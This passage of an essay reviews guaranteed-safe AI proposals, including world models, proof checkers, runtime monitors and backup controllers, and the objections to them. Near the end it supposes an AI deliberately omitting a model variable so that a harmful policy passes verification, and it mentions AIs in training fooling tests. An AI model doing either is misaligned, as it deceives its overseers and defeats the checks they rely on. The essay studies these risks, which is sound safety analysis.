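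The same effect can invalidate an estimate of e. A model might be off by 10⁻⁴ on average because it is perfect in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and completely wrong in the remaining one. The average is a fair guide for a policy that encounters ordinary situations. But if the model wrongly predicts that the remaining situation is safe and profitable, an optimizer will favor policies that steer toward it, and these policies face an error of 1 instead of 10⁻⁴. The bound p + Te remains valid under optimization only if e bounds the model's error in every situation the policy could bring about, including those nobody has observed.

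A flawed specification is vulnerable to the same pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may track people's judgments well in normal conditions but diverge from them once a system optimizes for it.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Mars rover Perseverance, but their proof covered errors in the code, not whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof of the software would not reduce the other 80 percent.

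Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This is a good defense of writing the assumptions down, but it does not justify describing a result about the model as a guarantee about the world, which is where Dickson's complaint is strongest. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but also thinks that many papers claim too much for it (*Formal Verification is Overrated*). Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Hatfield-Dodds recommends combining it with other methods.

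#### Narrower questions

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate several years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers had only just managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also lack starting data. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

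A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the proposal concerns narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain pathogens. A machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the body. The 2024 paper gives this example, but it also proposes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to the second proposal. Checking orders against a list is feasible, but the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

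Dalrymple's founding thesis likewise gives criteria for domains that suit the method. Scientists should already understand the domain in principle, small differences at the start should not make its future unpredictable, and there should be existing controllers to compare with. Electricity grids come close to meeting these criteria, but a general-purpose assistant that can write to anyone about anything does not.

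The 2024 paper argues that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well, so models accurate enough for verification must be possible. But such an AI can watch what happens and correct its plan as it goes, so it may succeed with a poor model. It also has to predict only what matters to its own plan, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every way harm could occur, in a form people can audit.

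#### Sets of models

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry identify modeling the environment as a basic obstacle. Cache protocols and device drivers have well-defined interfaces, but for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables. A model that allows the other road users to do anything does not solve this, because it produces so many false alarms that the check becomes useless. Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the proposal's supporters know this objection well.

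The proposal is to use a set of models wide enough to contain the truth but narrow enough to permit useful policies. If the real probabilities always lie within the set, the proved bound p holds in the real world without the extra Te, but p is larger. For the door that closes on one move in 10,000, a cautious engineer might allow for any probability up to one in 5,000. The verifier then calculates a risk of up to 18 percent over 1,000 moves. This figure is valid, unlike the earlier zero, but a gatekeeper that requires a risk of at most one in a million would not let the robot move at all.

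Dalrymple hoped that every harmful plan would show its harm in at least one model in the set, while ordinary policies would still pass. According to the comment on his 2022 post, much of the plan's difficulty lies in this step, and if it works, someone should be able to demonstrate it on a toy example. A set also helps only with uncertainty that someone has thought to include. For example, models that differ only in their values for the door's motor don't account for a child holding the door shut.

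#### Monitors and backup controllers

Since some surprises will remain, Seshia and colleagues propose identifying assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor while it runs. The 2024 paper adds a backup controller. Simply switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, for example, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop. The backup should have less to achieve and rely on weaker assumptions than the main policy.

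A monitor and a backup could greatly reduce the risk. If every departure from the model would cause harm without intervention, the 10 percent bound above is also the limit on the risk of harm. If a monitor catches 99 percent of departures in time and the backup then succeeds in 99 percent of cases, that limit falls to 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.2 percent. These percentages also need evidence, and the failures may not be independent, because a faulty sensor can give false readings to the policy, the monitor and the backup at once.

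Timing matters as much as accuracy. If the door closes once in 10,000 moves, the first observation that contradicts the model may be the collision. To prevent the collision, the monitor has to detect an earlier sign, such as the door starting to swing, while the robot still has time to back out. Other harms may build up where the system has no sensors.

#### The machine in front of you

Dickson's last objection is practical. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesizer is correct, a buyer cannot easily check that the machine they receive matches the proof and has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence about the system they are using. The 2024 paper suggests hardware that reveals tampering, and Ammann lists this problem among those the programme still has to work on. Dickson is probably right that such proofs will need to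 be backed up by physical inspections.

### What AI-written proofs and models change

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help much with models until it was far beyond human level, which would be too late. The first prediction has held up well, as AI can now write difficult proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a checker can reject any mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder for an AI in training to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases.

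AI can write world models too, but no comparable checker exists for them. Software can test whether a model is consistent, and people can test its predictions against data, but neither test can show that the model includes everything important. The 2024 paper therefore ranks world models partly by how well people can inspect them. A black-box neural network that simulates the world ranks low, below a model that AI helped to write and human experts have fully audited.

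Auditing a large world model takes a lot of work. Dalrymple took encouragement from Google's codebase, which has several billion lines. He wrote that at least three people have reviewed each one. This is only partly reassuring, because programmers find many of the errors that reviewers miss when the code runs every day and something visibly breaks. An error in the part of a world model that describes rare disasters may stay hidden until one happens.

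AI can make the audit more effective. Dalrymple's 2022 design includes AI services that search for courses of events that the model allows but would surprise people, and for outcomes that satisfy the specification but people would reject. For the robot, such a service might prompt people to consider whether the door can close during a move. The verdict depends on what the model assumes about this, but someone still has to find out how the real door behaves.

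If the same AI system writes both the model and the policy, it will probably overlook the same things in both, and the proof checker will still accept the result. The AI could also deliberately leave out of the model the variable that would reveal a policy's harm, so that the policy gets approved. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI can speed up this work without anyone having to trust it blindly, but lists as an open question how far the benefit depends on the AI being reliable and aligned with human aims.

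As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit carefully. Some of these are matters of fact, such as how often a valve sticks, while others are choices about acceptable risk. A limit of one blackout in a million hours allows a single grid to fail about once in 114 years, but across 100 such grids it allows nearly one blackout a year. The programme also funds work on how the people who would bear such risks can help set the limit.
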